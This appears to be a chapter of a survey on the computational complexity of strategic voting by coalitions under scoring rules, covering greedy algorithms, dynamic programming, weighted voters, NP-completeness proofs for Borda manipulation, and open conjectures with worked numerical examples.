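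To construct the five ballots, we list the rivals to leave out, each as often as its lead requires, and add c5 to fill the tenth place: c1, c1, c1, c2, c2, c2, c3, c3, c4, c5. We then assign the entries in order to ballots 1 through 5, going through the ballots twice. Ballot 1 leaves out c1 and c2, ballots 2 and 3 leave out c1 and c3, ballot 4 leaves out c2 and c4, and ballot 5 leaves out c2 and c5. No ballot has to leave out the same rival twice, because no lead is larger than 5.

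Lin also describes a greedy method, in which each manipulator in turn approves p and the t−1 rivals with the lowest current scores. This method uses the fewest possible manipulators. Suppose k ballots are enough, so that no lead exceeds k and the positive leads add up to at most k(m−t). At most m−t rivals can have a lead of exactly k, and the greedy ballot approves none of them, so afterwards no lead exceeds k−1. If at least m−t rivals had positive leads, the sum has fallen by m−t. If fewer did, each of those leads has fallen by one, leaving fewer than m−t positive leads of at most k−1 each. In both cases the positive leads now add up to at most (k−1)(m−t), so k−1 more ballots are enough. The argument also holds when t is not constant, for example when everyone approves half of the candidates.

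The minimum is easy to compute for these rules because the manipulators may cast any ballots they like. Lin compares this problem with two others, replacing k of the existing ballots and adding k ballots from a given list. Under t-veto, the last t ranks earn no points and every other rank earns one.

| Rule | Write k new ballots | Replace k existing ballots | Add k ballots from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
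| Plurality, 2-approval | in P | in P | in P |
| 3-approval | in P | NP-complete | in P |
| t-approval, fixed t ≥ 4 | in P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Veto, 2-veto | in P | in P | in P |
| 3-veto | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| t-veto, fixed t ≥ 4 | in P | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### A third score defeats the greedy choice

With three scores, a manipulator has to decide both whom to penalise and how heavily. The penalty of a rank is s1 minus that rank's score, which is the number of points p gains on the rival placed there. Candidate p wins once every rival's penalties add up to at least that rival's lead over p.

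Hemaspaandra and Schnoor give an example in which last place carries a penalty of 3, the place above it a penalty of 2, and all other places none. With five candidates, the scoring vector is (3, 3, 3, 1, 0). Two manipulators want to elect p, but rivals c1, c2 and c3 lead p by 4, 3 and 3 points. The fifth candidate, d, is too far behind to matter. These leads come from six truthful ballots that end in p > d, p > d, c2 > p, c2 > c1, c3 > d and c3 > d.

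The obvious greedy choice puts the rival with the largest lead last. The first manipulator then puts c1 last and c2 next to last, which leaves leads of 1, 1 and 3. The second puts c3 last and can penalise only one of the other two, so one rival stays ahead by a point. The manipulators can succeed, but only if neither puts c1 last. If c1 receives a penalty of 3, it still needs a second penalty, which leaves only two penalties for c2 and c3. At least one of those is a 2, which cannot cancel a lead of 3. The manipulators must therefore both put c1 next to last, and one must put c2 last and the other c3.

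### Counting penalties instead of choosing ballots

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor avoid the greedy choice by deciding first how many penalties of each size every rival gets.

**Theorem.** Suppose a scoring rule has a vector for every number of candidates, and a polynomial-time algorithm can write these vectors out. If there is a constant c such that no vector contains more than c different scores, then the decision problem for the rule is in P.

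Repeated yes/no tests then find k* in polynomial time too. The theorem covers t-approval, the vector (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), and the Eurovision Song Contest points (12, 10, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then zeros), which have eleven different values however many songs compete. The scores may grow with the number of candidates, as long as the number of different scores does not. Borda has m different scores, so the theorem does not cover it.

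For a fixed k, let d2, ..., dr be the distinct positive penalties. If mj ranks carry the penalty dj, the k ballots contain k·mj copies of it. The algorithm goes through the rivals one at a time and fills in a table M. The entry M(ℓ; q2, ..., qr) is true if the first ℓ rivals can together take exactly qj copies of each dj so that each rival's penalties cancel its lead and no rival gets more than k of them.

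With no rivals, only M(0; 0, ..., 0) is true. For ℓ ≥ 1, M(ℓ; q2, ..., qr) is true exactly when there are whole numbers x2, ..., xr, the penalties for rival cℓ, such that

- each xj is between 0 and qj,
- x2 + ... + xr ≤ k,
- d2·x2 + ... + dr·xr is at least the lead of cℓ, and
- M(ℓ−1; q2 − x2, ..., qr − xr) is true.

The k manipulators can elect p if and only if M(m−1; k·m2, ..., k·mr) is true. This method is called dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building a table of answers to smaller versions of it.

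In the example the stock is two 2s and two 3s. The table below writes (2, 1) for two 2s and one 3.

| Rival | Lead | Penalties that cancel the lead | Stock that the rivals so far can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 4 | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |
| c2 | 3 | (0, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) |
| c3 | 3 | (0, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| d | −5 | any, including none | (2, 2) |

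The whole stock appears in the last row, so the answer is yes. Reading the table backwards shows which scores each candidate receives. The entry for c3 can come only from adding one 3 to (2, 1), and (2, 1) can come only from giving two 2s to c1 and one 3 to c2.

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor use Hall's theorem to build the ballots one at a time from these counts, as in the proof of the conversion theorem. That proof requires every rival to have exactly one penalty per ballot, which holds if we count zero penalties too. In the example, this produces the two ballots described above.

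The table has at most m·(km+1)^(r−1) entries, and filling each one takes at most (k+1)^(r−1) trials. Since k never needs to exceed (N+1)(m−1) for N truthful voters, the total is polynomial when r is bounded. With ten candidates, 100 manipulators and penalties on the last two ranks only, there are about 92,000 entries and at most 5,151 trials per entry, or fewer than half a billion trials in total. Under Borda, nine ranks would carry different penalties, and the same table would have almost 10^19 entries.

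### Few candidates

With a fixed number of candidates m there are at most m different scores, so the theorem puts the decision problem in P for every scoring rule, including Borda. A simpler method is to try every combination of manipulators' ballots. Only the number of manipulators casting each of the m! rankings matters, and for fixed m there are only polynomially many ways to choose these numbers. Lin warns that this method is hard to use in practice even for moderate m. With five candidates and 100 manipulators who all rank p first, there are 24 possible rankings and more than 10^24 combinations.

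Both methods have the number of candidates in the exponent of k, but an approach based on integer programming does not. Lenstra proved in 1983 that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a set of linear inequalities has a whole-number solution when the number of unknowns is fixed. The inequalities describe a convex region. If the region is wide in every direction, it must contain a whole-number point. If it is thin in some direction, only a limited number of parallel slices through it can contain such points, and the algorithm searches each slice, which has one dimension fewer. This limit depends on the number of unknowns, not on the size of the numbers in the inequalities.

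Betzler and colleagues note that Borda manipulation is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. Yang (2014), in *Election Attacks with Few Candidates*, proved the same for all positional scoring rules and for many other voting rules, including Copeland and maximin. The proof uses the larger kind of program, with one unknown for each of the m! rankings.

The method also works for very large electorates. If the input lists how many voters cast each ranking, a few digits can describe millions of voters. The minimum k* may then be in the millions, and the table above becomes enormous. The running time of Lenstra's algorithm stays polynomial in the number of digits, and *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* uses this to show that many bribery problems with a fixed set of candidates are in P even with this compact input.

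A running time written as f(m) times a polynomial does not show how fast f grows. With one unknown per ranking, the running time is exponential in m! or worse. *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* (Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, 2018) describes the earlier algorithm for Borda manipulation as double-exponential in m, with m in an exponent of an exponent. For rules that give at most m points per rank, the paper reduces the running time to 2^O(m^6 log m)·n³, where n is the size of the input. This is a large improvement in theory, but m^6 log m is still more than three million for ten candidates. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) applies Lenstra's theorem to two other voting rules and describes the constant as too large for practical use.

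For plain manipulation, the count matrix from the previous section gives a smaller worst-case bound. It has only (m−1)² unknowns besides k, and Kannan's 1987 refinement of Lenstra's method needs about u^O(u) steps for u unknowns, so the exponent grows like m² log m. Knop and colleagues need a larger exponent because they solve a more general problem, in which each voter may charge a different price for each change to the ballot. Even the smaller bound is about 10^157 steps for ten candidates if the constant hidden in O(u) is one. These worst-case bounds are a poor guide to how long a typical election takes.

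### Rules between the bounded case and Borda

Under many rules, the number of different scores grows as candidates are added but stays far smaller than under Borda. For example, the ranks could form tiers that double in size (first place, second place, places 3–4, places 5–8 and so on), with each tier earning one point less than the one above. There are then only 11 different scores with 1,024 candidates, and 21 with about a million. The dynamic program takes roughly (km)^O(log m) steps in this case. This running time is called quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

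Hemaspaandra and Schnoor remark that their approach gives quasi-polynomial algorithms whenever the scores are small enough and grow slowly enough. They conclude that manipulation is very unlikely to be NP-complete for all the rules their theorem leaves out. If one of the quasi-polynomial cases were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, because a reduction lengthens the input only polynomially, and few researchers believe that such algorithms exist for all of NP.

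Hemaspaandra and Schnoor conjecture that no dichotomy theorem exists for unweighted manipulation. A dichotomy theorem sorts a family of problems into those in P and those that are NP-complete, with nothing in between. Ladner proved in 1975 that if P and NP differ, NP contains problems of neither kind, but natural examples are rare. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor expect scoring rules to produce manipulation problems of several intermediate degrees of difficulty. As a first step, they would like to prove, under some reasonable assumption, that the rules with a bounded number of scores are the only ones with manipulation problems in P, or to find a counterexample. They consider a counterexample conceivable, since a greedy method might work for some rule.

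The same paper proves a dichotomy for the related problem of replacing ballots, covering rules whose vector for m + 1 candidates comes from inserting one score into the vector for m. Replacing k ballots is in P for plurality, 2-approval, 3-veto, the vector (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), and rules that penalise only the last two ranks, and it is NP-complete for all the others. The rules for which it is in P have at most three different scores, so manipulation is in P for them too.

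The conjecture still appears to be open. Later work on unweighted manipulation has focused mainly on when the Borda rule becomes hard to manipulate. In *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda*, for example, two manipulators face two truthful voters, one of whom has weight w. If w is at most 1, the manipulators always succeed by each reversing one truthful ballot and moving p to the top. For any fixed w above 1, the problem is NP-hard.

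### Weighted voters

When manipulators have different weights, the problem is hard for almost every scoring rule. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Dichotomy for Voting Systems*, proved that for a fixed scoring vector the weighted problem is in P if s2 = s3 = ... = sm and NP-complete otherwise. They call the condition for hardness "diversity of dislike" because it requires at least two different scores among the ranks below the first. The only easy rules are plurality, its rescaled versions, and rules under which all candidates always tie. Veto, t-approval with t between 2 and m−1, and Borda are all hard with three or more candidates.

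With three candidates, the even-split argument given earlier for veto works for any vector (s1, s2, 0) with s2 > 0. Suppose the manipulators' weights add up to 2K and rivals a and b both lead p by 2K·s1 − K·s2. If every manipulator ranks p first, p is K·s2 points ahead of each rival before second-place points are counted. The manipulators' second-place votes give the two rivals 2K·s2 points in total, so p wins only if the manipulators who rank a second have a total weight of exactly K.

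Under Borda with a total weight of 12, both leads are 18 and both gaps are 6. Twelve manipulators of weight 1 succeed by splitting into two groups of six. Weights of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 also work, because 3 + 3 = 2 + 2 + 2. Three manipulators of weight 4 fail because they cannot be split into two groups of equal weight. For longer vectors, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra add two kinds of extra candidates. Some are so strong that they cannot receive any points, so they must fill the zero-point ranks, leaving room there for only one of a and b. The others are so weak that they can take any of the better ranks without threatening p.

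The proof needs truthful voters with very large weights, because replacing them with many voters of weight 1 could make the input exponentially long. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra point out that some earlier proofs contain this mistake and that using heavily weighted voters corrects it. Unless P = NP, a rule can be NP-hard to manipulate without weights only if its number of different scores keeps growing with the number of candidates, as it does under Borda.

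## Why is the exact minimum hard to find under the Borda rule?

Under the Borda rule every rank earns a different score, so the counting method for rules with few scores becomes too slow as candidates are added. A fast procedure for a single manipulator has existed since 1989, but for another 22 years nobody knew whether there was one for two or more. Zuckerman and colleagues conjectured that the problem is NP-complete. Xia and colleagues left the question open in 2010, when researchers had already classified almost every other prominent voting rule. In 2011, Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger and, independently, Davies, Katsirelos, Narodytska and Walsh proved that UCM under Borda is NP-complete even with only two manipulators.

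### A rule built to be hard

A year earlier, Xia and colleagues gave the first hardness proof for unweighted votes under a scoring rule, and they had to invent a rule for it. The rule applies to elections with 8K² + 1 candidates, where K is a whole number. First place earns 10K points. Each score from 10K−1 down to 9K goes to 2K ranks, 7K goes to 2K² ranks, 3K goes to another 2K² ranks, and each score from K down to 1 goes to 2K ranks. With K = 2, there are 33 candidates. First place earns 20 points, four ranks earn 19, four earn 18, eight earn 14, eight earn 6, four earn 2 and four earn 1.

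The proof starts from a strongly NP-complete problem called numerical matching with target sums. The input is three equally long lists of whole numbers: A, B and the targets. The task is to match every target with one number from A and one from B that add up to it, using each number once. If A is 1, 2 and B is 5, 7, the targets 7 and 8 can be matched, but 5 and 10 cannot.

The election has one rival for each target, and with two manipulators that rival's gap equals the target. Other rivals, called fillers, use up unwanted scores. A filler has a gap of 3K + e, where e is a score between 1 and K. Because the gaps leave no slack, it must take 3K on one ballot and e on the other. The fillers use up all the low scores except those that match the numbers in A and B, so each target rival must take two of the remaining scores. Xia and colleagues first enlarge the numbers so that two from A always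 add up to less than any target and two from B always add up to more. Each target rival must then take one score from A and one from B, which solves the matching problem.

The trick depends on having many ranks with the same score. A Borda ballot contains each score only once, so fillers cannot produce arbitrary lists A and B. If tightness forces q rivals into the last q places, both lists are 0, 1, ..., q−1. A hardness proof for Borda therefore needs a matching problem that stays hard when both lists are consecutive numbers.

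### Two orderings with given sums

The input to the problem that Davies and colleagues call Permutation Sum is a list of whole numbers X1 ≤ X2 ≤ ... ≤ Xq that add up to q(q+1). The question is whether two permutations σ and π of the numbers 1 to q satisfy σ(i) + π(i) = Xi for every i. The total has to be q(q+1) because each permutation contributes 1 + 2 + ... + q = q(q+1)/2. Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra proved in 2004 that this problem is strongly NP-complete.

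The problem came from scheduling. Every job needs one unit of time on each of two machines, with a fixed wait of ui units between them. If job i is σ(i)-th on the first machine and π(i)-th from the end on the second, the schedule takes at least σ(i) + ui + π(i) units. When the waits are so long that this bound must equal the total time T for every job, finding a schedule means finding two permutations σ and π with σ(i) + π(i) = T − ui.

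The sequence X = (3, 4, 6, 7) adds up to 20 = 4·5, and the permutations σ = (1, 3, 2, 4) and π = (2, 1, 4, 3) sum to it position by position. To find them, we might start with the extremes, since 3 can only be 1 + 2 or 2 + 1 and 7 can only be 3 + 4 or 4 + 3. If we choose 1 + 2 and 3 + 4, then σ has 2 and 4 left and π has 1 and 3 left. Every remaining pair has an odd sum, but we still need 4 and 6. If we choose 1 + 2 and 4 + 3, then σ has 2 and 3 left and π has 1 and 4 left, which give 3 + 1 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6. Both choices for 7 use the same two numbers, and we can't tell which is right from the 3 or the 7 alone.

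Filling in one permutation sensibly and then the other also fails. If σ gives the larger numbers to the larger sums, then σ = (1, 2, 3, 4) and π would have to be (2, 2, 3, 3), which is not a permutation.

Once one permutation is fixed, subtracting it from the sums gives the other. With two Borda manipulators, if we know the first ballot, we can build the second by giving the highest score to the rival with the most room left, the next highest to the rival with the next most room, and so on. The hard part is finding a first ballot that leaves the right remainders, and with n rivals there are n! possibilities. Betzler and colleagues asked whether there is a faster method than trying them all. Yang and Guo answered with an algorithm that takes about 4^m steps for two manipulators and m candidates, ignoring polynomial factors. With 20 candidates that is about 10^12, compared with about 10^17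 possible first ballots.

### From permutations to an election

The reduction by Davies and colleagues turns any list X1, ..., Xq into a Borda election in which two manipulators can elect p exactly when the two permutations exist. We may assume that every Xi is between 2 and 2q, since otherwise the permutations cannot exist.

The election has q+3 candidates: p, the rivals c1, ..., cq, and two extra rivals, d and e. The truthful ballots should give

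- C points to p,
- C + 2(q+2) − Xi points to each ci,
- C + 2(q+2) points to d, and
- at most C points to e,

where C is some whole number. The pairs of ballots described earlier can produce these scores, with e as the candidate who falls behind. Going through the list, we need q² + 5q + 4 pairs. This is polynomial in q, so the election is not too large to write down.

Two manipulators who rank p first add 2(q+2) points to its score. The gap of ci is therefore Xi, the gap of d is 0, and the gap of e is at least 2(q+2).

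**If the permutations exist, p can win.** The first manipulator gives q+2 points to p, q+1 to e, σ(i) to each ci and 0 to d. The second does the same with π in place of σ. Each ci receives σ(i) + π(i) = Xi points, which is exactly its gap. Candidate d receives nothing, and e receives 2(q+1), which is less than its gap. So p shares first place with d and all the ci.

**If p can win, the permutations exist.** We may assume that both manipulators rank p first. Since d has a gap of 0, both must rank it last. The scores 1, 2, ..., q+1 are left on each ballot for c1, ..., cq and e. The rivals c1, ..., cq together get at least 1 + 2 + ... + q points per ballot, or q(q+1) from both. Their gaps add up to X1 + ... + Xq, which is also q(q+1). So they receive exactly the minimum, which means that e takes the score q+1 on both ballots and the ci share out 1 to q on each. No ci can exceed its gap, and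 the totals match, so each ci gets exactly Xi. Reading off the scores of c1, ..., cq on the two ballots gives σ and π. ∎

The rival d takes last place, so the scores of the ci run from 1 to q, as the permutations require. The rival e is the candidate that loses points in the truthful ballots, and it then takes the two scores that are too high for the ci.

For X = (3, 4, 6, 7), q is 4 and there are seven candidates. The construction uses 40 pairs, or 80 truthful ballots. The table shows the truthful scores, the gaps for two manipulators, and the ballots that come from the permutations above.

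| Candidate | Truthful score | Gap | First ballot | Second ballot | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 240 | | 6 | 6 | 252 |
| c1 | 249 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 252 |
| c2 | 248 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 252 |
| c3 | 246 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 252 |
| c4 | 245 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 252 |
| d | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 252 |
| e | 200 | 52 | 5 | 5 | 210 |

The ballots are p > e > c4 > c2 > c3 > c1 > d and p > e > c3 > c4 > c1 > c2 > d. Ranking the rivals from the lowest truthful score to the highest on the first ballot would fail, because c1 to c4 would then have room for only 2, 2, 3 and 3 more points, and one of them would have to take 4 on the second ballot.

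In these elections k* is always 2 or 3, provided we first discard the lists in which the j smallest numbers add up to less than j(j+1) for some j, since those have no solution. One manipulator is not enough, because d leads p by 2(q+2) and one ballot can cut a lead by at most q+2. Three are enough if they vote as follows. All three rank p first and e second. One gives i points to each ci and none to d, and the other two rank these q+1 rivals in opposite orders, so that each rival gets q points from the two together. Then ci receives q+i points, which is less than its gap, now Xi + q + 2, because Xi is at least the average of the i smallest numbers, and that average is at least i+1. Candidate d receives q points, which is less than its gap of q+2.

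The hard part is therefore telling whether the minimum is two or three manipulators. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the smallest coalition, or even guarantee one less than 1.5 times the minimum size. However, a fast algorithm can always find a coalition with at most one manipulator more than the minimum.

### Three truthful voters are enough

Davies and colleagues construct an election with few extra candidates but many voters. Betzler and colleagues start from the same permutation problem but use only three truthful ballots and many extra candidates.

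Suppose q rivals are to have given gaps that add up to q(q−1), so that they have to share the q lowest scores on both manipulators' ballots. Let z be the largest number of these rivals with the same gap. Betzler and colleagues add 8zq dummy candidates, which makes M = 8zq + q rivals in all. Candidate p is in place 3M/4 on each of the three truthful ballots. A rival with gap G takes the places

- M/4 − 2xq + G on the first ballot,
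- b + 1 on the second, and
- 2xq − (b + 1) on the third,

where b is the number of the q rivals that come before it in a fixed list sorted by gap, and x is its position among those with the same gap. The terms with x and b keep any two rivals from landing in the same place, and they cancel when we add up the places. The sum is M/4 + G for the rival and 9M/4 for p. Each place further down costs one point, so p is 2M − G points behind. Two first places are worth 2M points to p, which leaves the rival a gap of exactly G.

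For the four rivals in the example, the gaps should now be 1, 2, 4 and 5. Each is two smaller than before because, with no d in last place, the scores run from 0 to 3. No gap repeats, so z = 1 and there are 32 dummies, 36 rivals and 37 candidates.

| Candidate | Place on first ballot | Place on second | Place on third | Sum of places | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 101 | 1 |
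| c2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 100 | 2 |
| c3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 98 | 4 |
| c4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 97 | 5 |
| p | 27 | 27 | 27 | 81 | 30 | |

The dummies fill the other places. Betzler and colleagues divide them into three groups that rotate through the top, middle and bottom, so that no dummy scores well on all three ballots. In the example, groups of 11, 11 and 10 keep every dummy below 60 points. The manipulators can rank the dummies directly below p, in opposite orders, which gives each dummy 39 more points. Every dummy then stays below p's final score of 102, so whether p wins depends only on how the manipulators arrange c1 to c4 in the last four places.

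Betzler and colleagues extend the result to any larger number of truthful voters, and to the version in which p must win outright. The result needs at least three truthful voters, because two manipulators always succeed against two truthful voters with one vote each. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* conjectures more generally that, for weighted truthful voters and coalitions of any size, manipulation is hard exactly when the manipulators have less total weight than the truthful voters.

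The problem is NP-hard even with five voters in total, which also rules out an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the number of voters, unless P = NP. Lenstra's theorem gives an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the number of candidates. The hardness proofs therefore concern elections with many candidates, and having many voters does not by itself make the problem hard.

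### What the hard elections look like

Betzler and colleagues traced the NP-completeness proof back to its origin to see which elections are hard. The proof starts from 3-Partition, a strongly NP-complete problem. The input is a number b and a list of 3r whole numbers, each larger than b and smaller than 2b, that add up to 4rb. The task is to divide the list into r groups that each add up to 4b. Every group must contain exactly three numbers, because two would add up to less than 4b and four to more. Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra reduced 3-Partition to their scheduling problem, which reduces to Permutation Sum and so to Borda manipulation.

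The resulting election has n = 4r²b + 4rb rivals, apart from any dummies. With two manipulators, their gaps are:

- n + 4b − 1 for 4r²b of the rivals,
- n − 4rb − 2 for 4rb − 3r of them, and
- n − 4rb − 2 + x for one rival for each number x on the list.

(Betzler and colleagues print n + 4b + 1 in the first line, but then the gaps would not add up to n(n−1), as tightness requires.)

For example, a list of six numbers between 101 and 199 that add up to 800 gives r = 2 and b = 100. The election has 2,400 rivals, of whom 1,600 have a gap of 2,799 and 794 have a gap of 1,598. The six numbers appear only in the gaps of the remaining six rivals.

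The two conditions given earlier help to locate such elections. Two manipulators can elect p only if, for every j, the j smallest gaps add up to at least j(j−1). They can always elect p if, for every j, this sum is at least 1.5·j(j−1). The sums in the example compare with these thresholds as follows.

| j | Sum of the j smallest gaps | Necessary: j(j−1) | Sufficient: 1.5·j(j−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
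| 800 | 1,279,200 | 639,200 | 958,800 |
| 1,400 | 2,958,600 | 1,958,600 | 2,937,900 |
| 2,000 | 4,638,000 | 3,998,000 | 5,997,000 |
| 2,400 | 5,757,600 | 5,757,600 | 8,636,400 |

The 800 rivals with the smallest gaps have plenty of room as a group. The sums fall below the sufficient threshold only from j = 1,415 onwards, when we have added 615 of the other 1,600 rivals, and the last row is exactly tight. Betzler and colleagues think a realistic election is unlikely to become tight only after many candidates are included. They also point out that we can't conclude anything directly from this about elections that do not come from the reduction.

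An election can be easy even when p is behind every rival, as it is here. If every gap is at least n−1, the manipulators can rank the rivals in any order on one ballot and in the reverse order on the other, which gives each rival n−1 points. A hard election therefore needs some strong opponents. Betzler and colleagues define these as rivals with a gap of at most n, and ask whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of strong opponents. The reduction does not rule this out, because it produces 4rb strong opponents from 3r numbers, and b can be large.

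They also ask what happens between the two thresholds, for example when the j smallest gaps always add up to at least j². The sufficient condition can hold even with a few strong opponents. For instance, one rival may have a gap of 0 if the other gaps are large enough.

### Larger coalitions

The proofs cover coalitions of two. This makes UCO NP-hard, since an algorithm for UCO has to handle elections with k* = 2. But they leave open whether, for example, there is a fast way to decide if exactly three manipulators can elect p.

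The obvious way to prove hardness for a fixed coalition of size t is to reduce from the problem of finding t permutations of 1 to q with given sums. Yu was convinced in 1996 that the construction for two permutations could be adapted to any fixed t ≥ 3. If so, the argument of Betzler and colleagues would show that Borda manipulation is NP-hard for every fixed coalition size of two or more. Yu died in 2002 without publishing a proof, and Betzler and colleagues expected one to be hard to find, because the construction for two is already intricate. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* still listed larger coalitions as open in 2020, and no proof seems to have appeared since.

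Adding a third manipulator to the existing proof and forcing that voter to cast a harmless ballot does not work. The gaps limit only each rival's total, and the manipulators can divide those points among three ballots in many more ways than among two.

The proofs also do not show whether the problem is hard when there are many more manipulators than candidates, as is usual in political elections. Betzler and colleagues suggest that it might become easy in that case.

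### When no two rivals are level

In the example with 2,400 rivals, nearly all the rivals share one of two gaps, which is typical of the reduction. Kanellopoulos, Mitropoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness, Tractability and Density Thresholds of finite Pinwheel Scheduling Variants* that Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra's proof relies heavily on repeated numbers, and that nobody knows whether the problem is NP-hard without them. They think modifying the proof to avoid repetition would be particularly challenging. Hulett, Will and Woeginger proved in 2008 that numerical matching with target sums stays strongly NP-complete when all the numbers are different, but in that problem the lists A and B can be chosen freely.

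With two Borda manipulators, a number repeats exactly when two rivals have the same truthful score, and therefore the same gap. If a conjecture from another branch of mathematics is true, the problem is easy when all the rivals have different truthful scores.

In 1957 Thoralf Skolem asked for which n one can write each of the numbers 1 to n twice in a row of 2n places, so that the two copies of each number h are exactly h places apart. This is possible for n = 4, for example with 4, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 1, 1, but not for n = 3. In *Perfect Skolem sets*, Nordh allowed any n positive whole numbers in place of 1 to n. One example in the paper is the set {2, 3, 5, 6}, with the sequence 5, 6, 2, 3, 2, 5, 3, 6.

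That sequence is our example in disguise. Davies and colleagues explain the connection for n rivals whose gaps add up to n(n−1). Give each rival the number 2n − 1 minus its gap. The gaps 1, 2, 4 and 5 of c1 to c4 become 6, 5, 3 and 2. Now write down the second ballot from the bottom up, followed by the first ballot from the top down, leaving out all the other candidates. This gives

c2, c1, c4, c3, c4, c2, c3, c1,

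and replacing the rivals by their numbers gives 5, 6, 2, 3, 2, 5, 3, 6. A rival with few points is near the start of the first half and near the end of the second half, so its two copies are far apart. In general, if it receives a points on one ballot and b on the other, the distance is 2n − 1 − (a + b). Two ballots that give every rival exactly its gap are therefore the same thing as a sequence with the required distances.

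Nordh conjectured that when the numbers are all different, simple necessary conditions on their sums are also sufficient. In terms of gaps, the conjecture is that two manipulators can elect p if no two rivals have the same gap, all the gaps add up to n(n−1), and the j smallest gaps add up to at least j(j−1) for every j. If the gaps add up to more than n(n−1), we can lower them one point at a time until they add up to n(n−1), each time choosing the smallest gap after the last j for which the j smallest gaps add up to exactly j(j−1). This never makes two gaps equal or breaks the condition on the j smallest gaps. If the conjecture is true, we could therefore decide whether two manipulators are enough in any election with distinct gaps just by sorting and adding.

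*A note on X-rays of permutations* (Nordh, 2017) shows that the conjecture is equivalent to one about the grids described earlier, in which each row and column contains one mark and the gaps fix the number of marks on each diagonal. When the gaps are distinct, each diagonal contains at most one mark. Even a polynomial algorithm for recognising which sets of diagonals are possible would be progress, and Nordh poses this as a separate problem. When gaps can repeat, the recognition problem is NP-complete.

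The conjecture can fail when gaps repeat. Nordh's smallest counterexample of this tight kind corresponds to six rivals with gaps 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 and 7. The partial sums are 3, 6, 9, 16, 23 and 30, and the required amounts are 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30, so the condition holds. But the two ballots contain four scores of 4 or 5. The rivals with a gap of 3 can take none of these, and the three with a gap of 7 can take only one each, because 4 + 4 exceeds 7. One of the four scores therefore cannot be placed.

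Eighteen truthful voters can give p 48 points, three rivals 57 each and the other three rivals 53 each. The lower bound from the partial sums is 2, but the minimum number of manipulators, k*, is 3. If three manipulators rank p first and give the six rivals, in the same order, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 points on two ballots and 2, 1, 0, 5, 4, 3 on the third, p finishes with 66 points, level with the strongest rival.

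Something similar happens in a scheduling problem called 2-Visits. Each task has a deadline d and needs two visits, the first within time d of the start and the second within time d of the first. A linear-time algorithm solves the problem when all the deadlines are different, but Kanellopoulos and colleagues proved that it is strongly NP-complete once two tasks may share a deadline. This does not prove Nordh's conjecture, because the two problems are not equivalent.

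The conjecture has stronger support from Nordh, who checked every set of up to 20 numbers by computer and found no exception. So for two manipulators and up to 20 rivals with different truthful scores, the partial sums determine whether p can win.

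## How close does writing the ballots one at a time come under the Borda rule?

The simplest way to build a coalition is to write its ballots one after another, each time holding back whichever rivals are furthest ahead. Under the Borda rule this never uses more than one manipulator beyond the minimum, even though finding the minimum itself is NP-hard. The greedy algorithm, which Davies and colleagues call Reverse, works as follows:

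1. Start from the candidates' truthful scores.
2. If no rival has more points than p, stop.
3. Write a ballot with p first and the rivals below in order of increasing current score, so that the weakest rival comes second and the strongest comes last. Break ties in any way.
4. Add the ballot's points to the scores and go back to step 2.

Each ballot requires sorting only m−1 numbers.

### Why one manipulator cannot do better

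If a single ballot can elect p, the greedy ballot does too. If a ballot elects p but ranks rival x above rival y although x has the higher current score, p still wins after x and y are swapped. Rival x gets fewer points than before. Rival y gets the points x used to get but has a lower current score, so its total is below x's total before the swap, which did not beat p. Repeating such swaps until no such pair is left gives the greedy ballot.

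Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) described a slightly different version of the method, which fills the ballot from the top, gives each place to any rival who can take it without overtaking p, and reports failure if there is none. If any rival can take a place, the one with the lowest score can. The swap argument needs only that a higher rank never earns fewer points than a lower one, so it holds for every scoring rule.

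The argument also applies to the last ballot of a larger coalition. Once the other ballots are fixed, the greedy choice for the last one is the best available, so if the algorithm fails to find the minimum number of manipulators, the mistake is in an earlier ballot.

### Where the algorithm loses the optimum

In the small election, with 3, 4 and 5 points for the rivals and none for p, the algorithm writes three ballots:

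| | c1 | c2 | c3 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful scores | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| After p > c1 > c2 > c3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| After p > c1 > c2 > c3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| After p > c3 > c2 > c1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

As we saw earlier, two ballots are enough, but the greedy algorithm misses this optimum because its first ballot, p > c1 > c2 > c3, is not in the only pair that works. That ballot leaves all three rivals on 5 points. The second ballot must give them 2, 1 and 0 points, so one of them reaches 7 and beats p, who finishes on 6. A good first ballot leaves the rivals with unequal scores, so that they can take 2, 1 and 0 points from the second ballot without passing p.

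The small election is the smallest member of an infinite family from Davies and colleagues. For any even number m of candidates, two truthful voters can give the rivals m/2 + 1, m/2 + 2, ..., m/2 + m − 1 points and p none. Two well-chosen ballots can always produce a tie among all m candidates, but the greedy algorithm gives the rivals equal totals with its first ballot and needs three ballots in all. With 100 candidates, its first two ballots leave the strongest rival on 247 points and p on 198.

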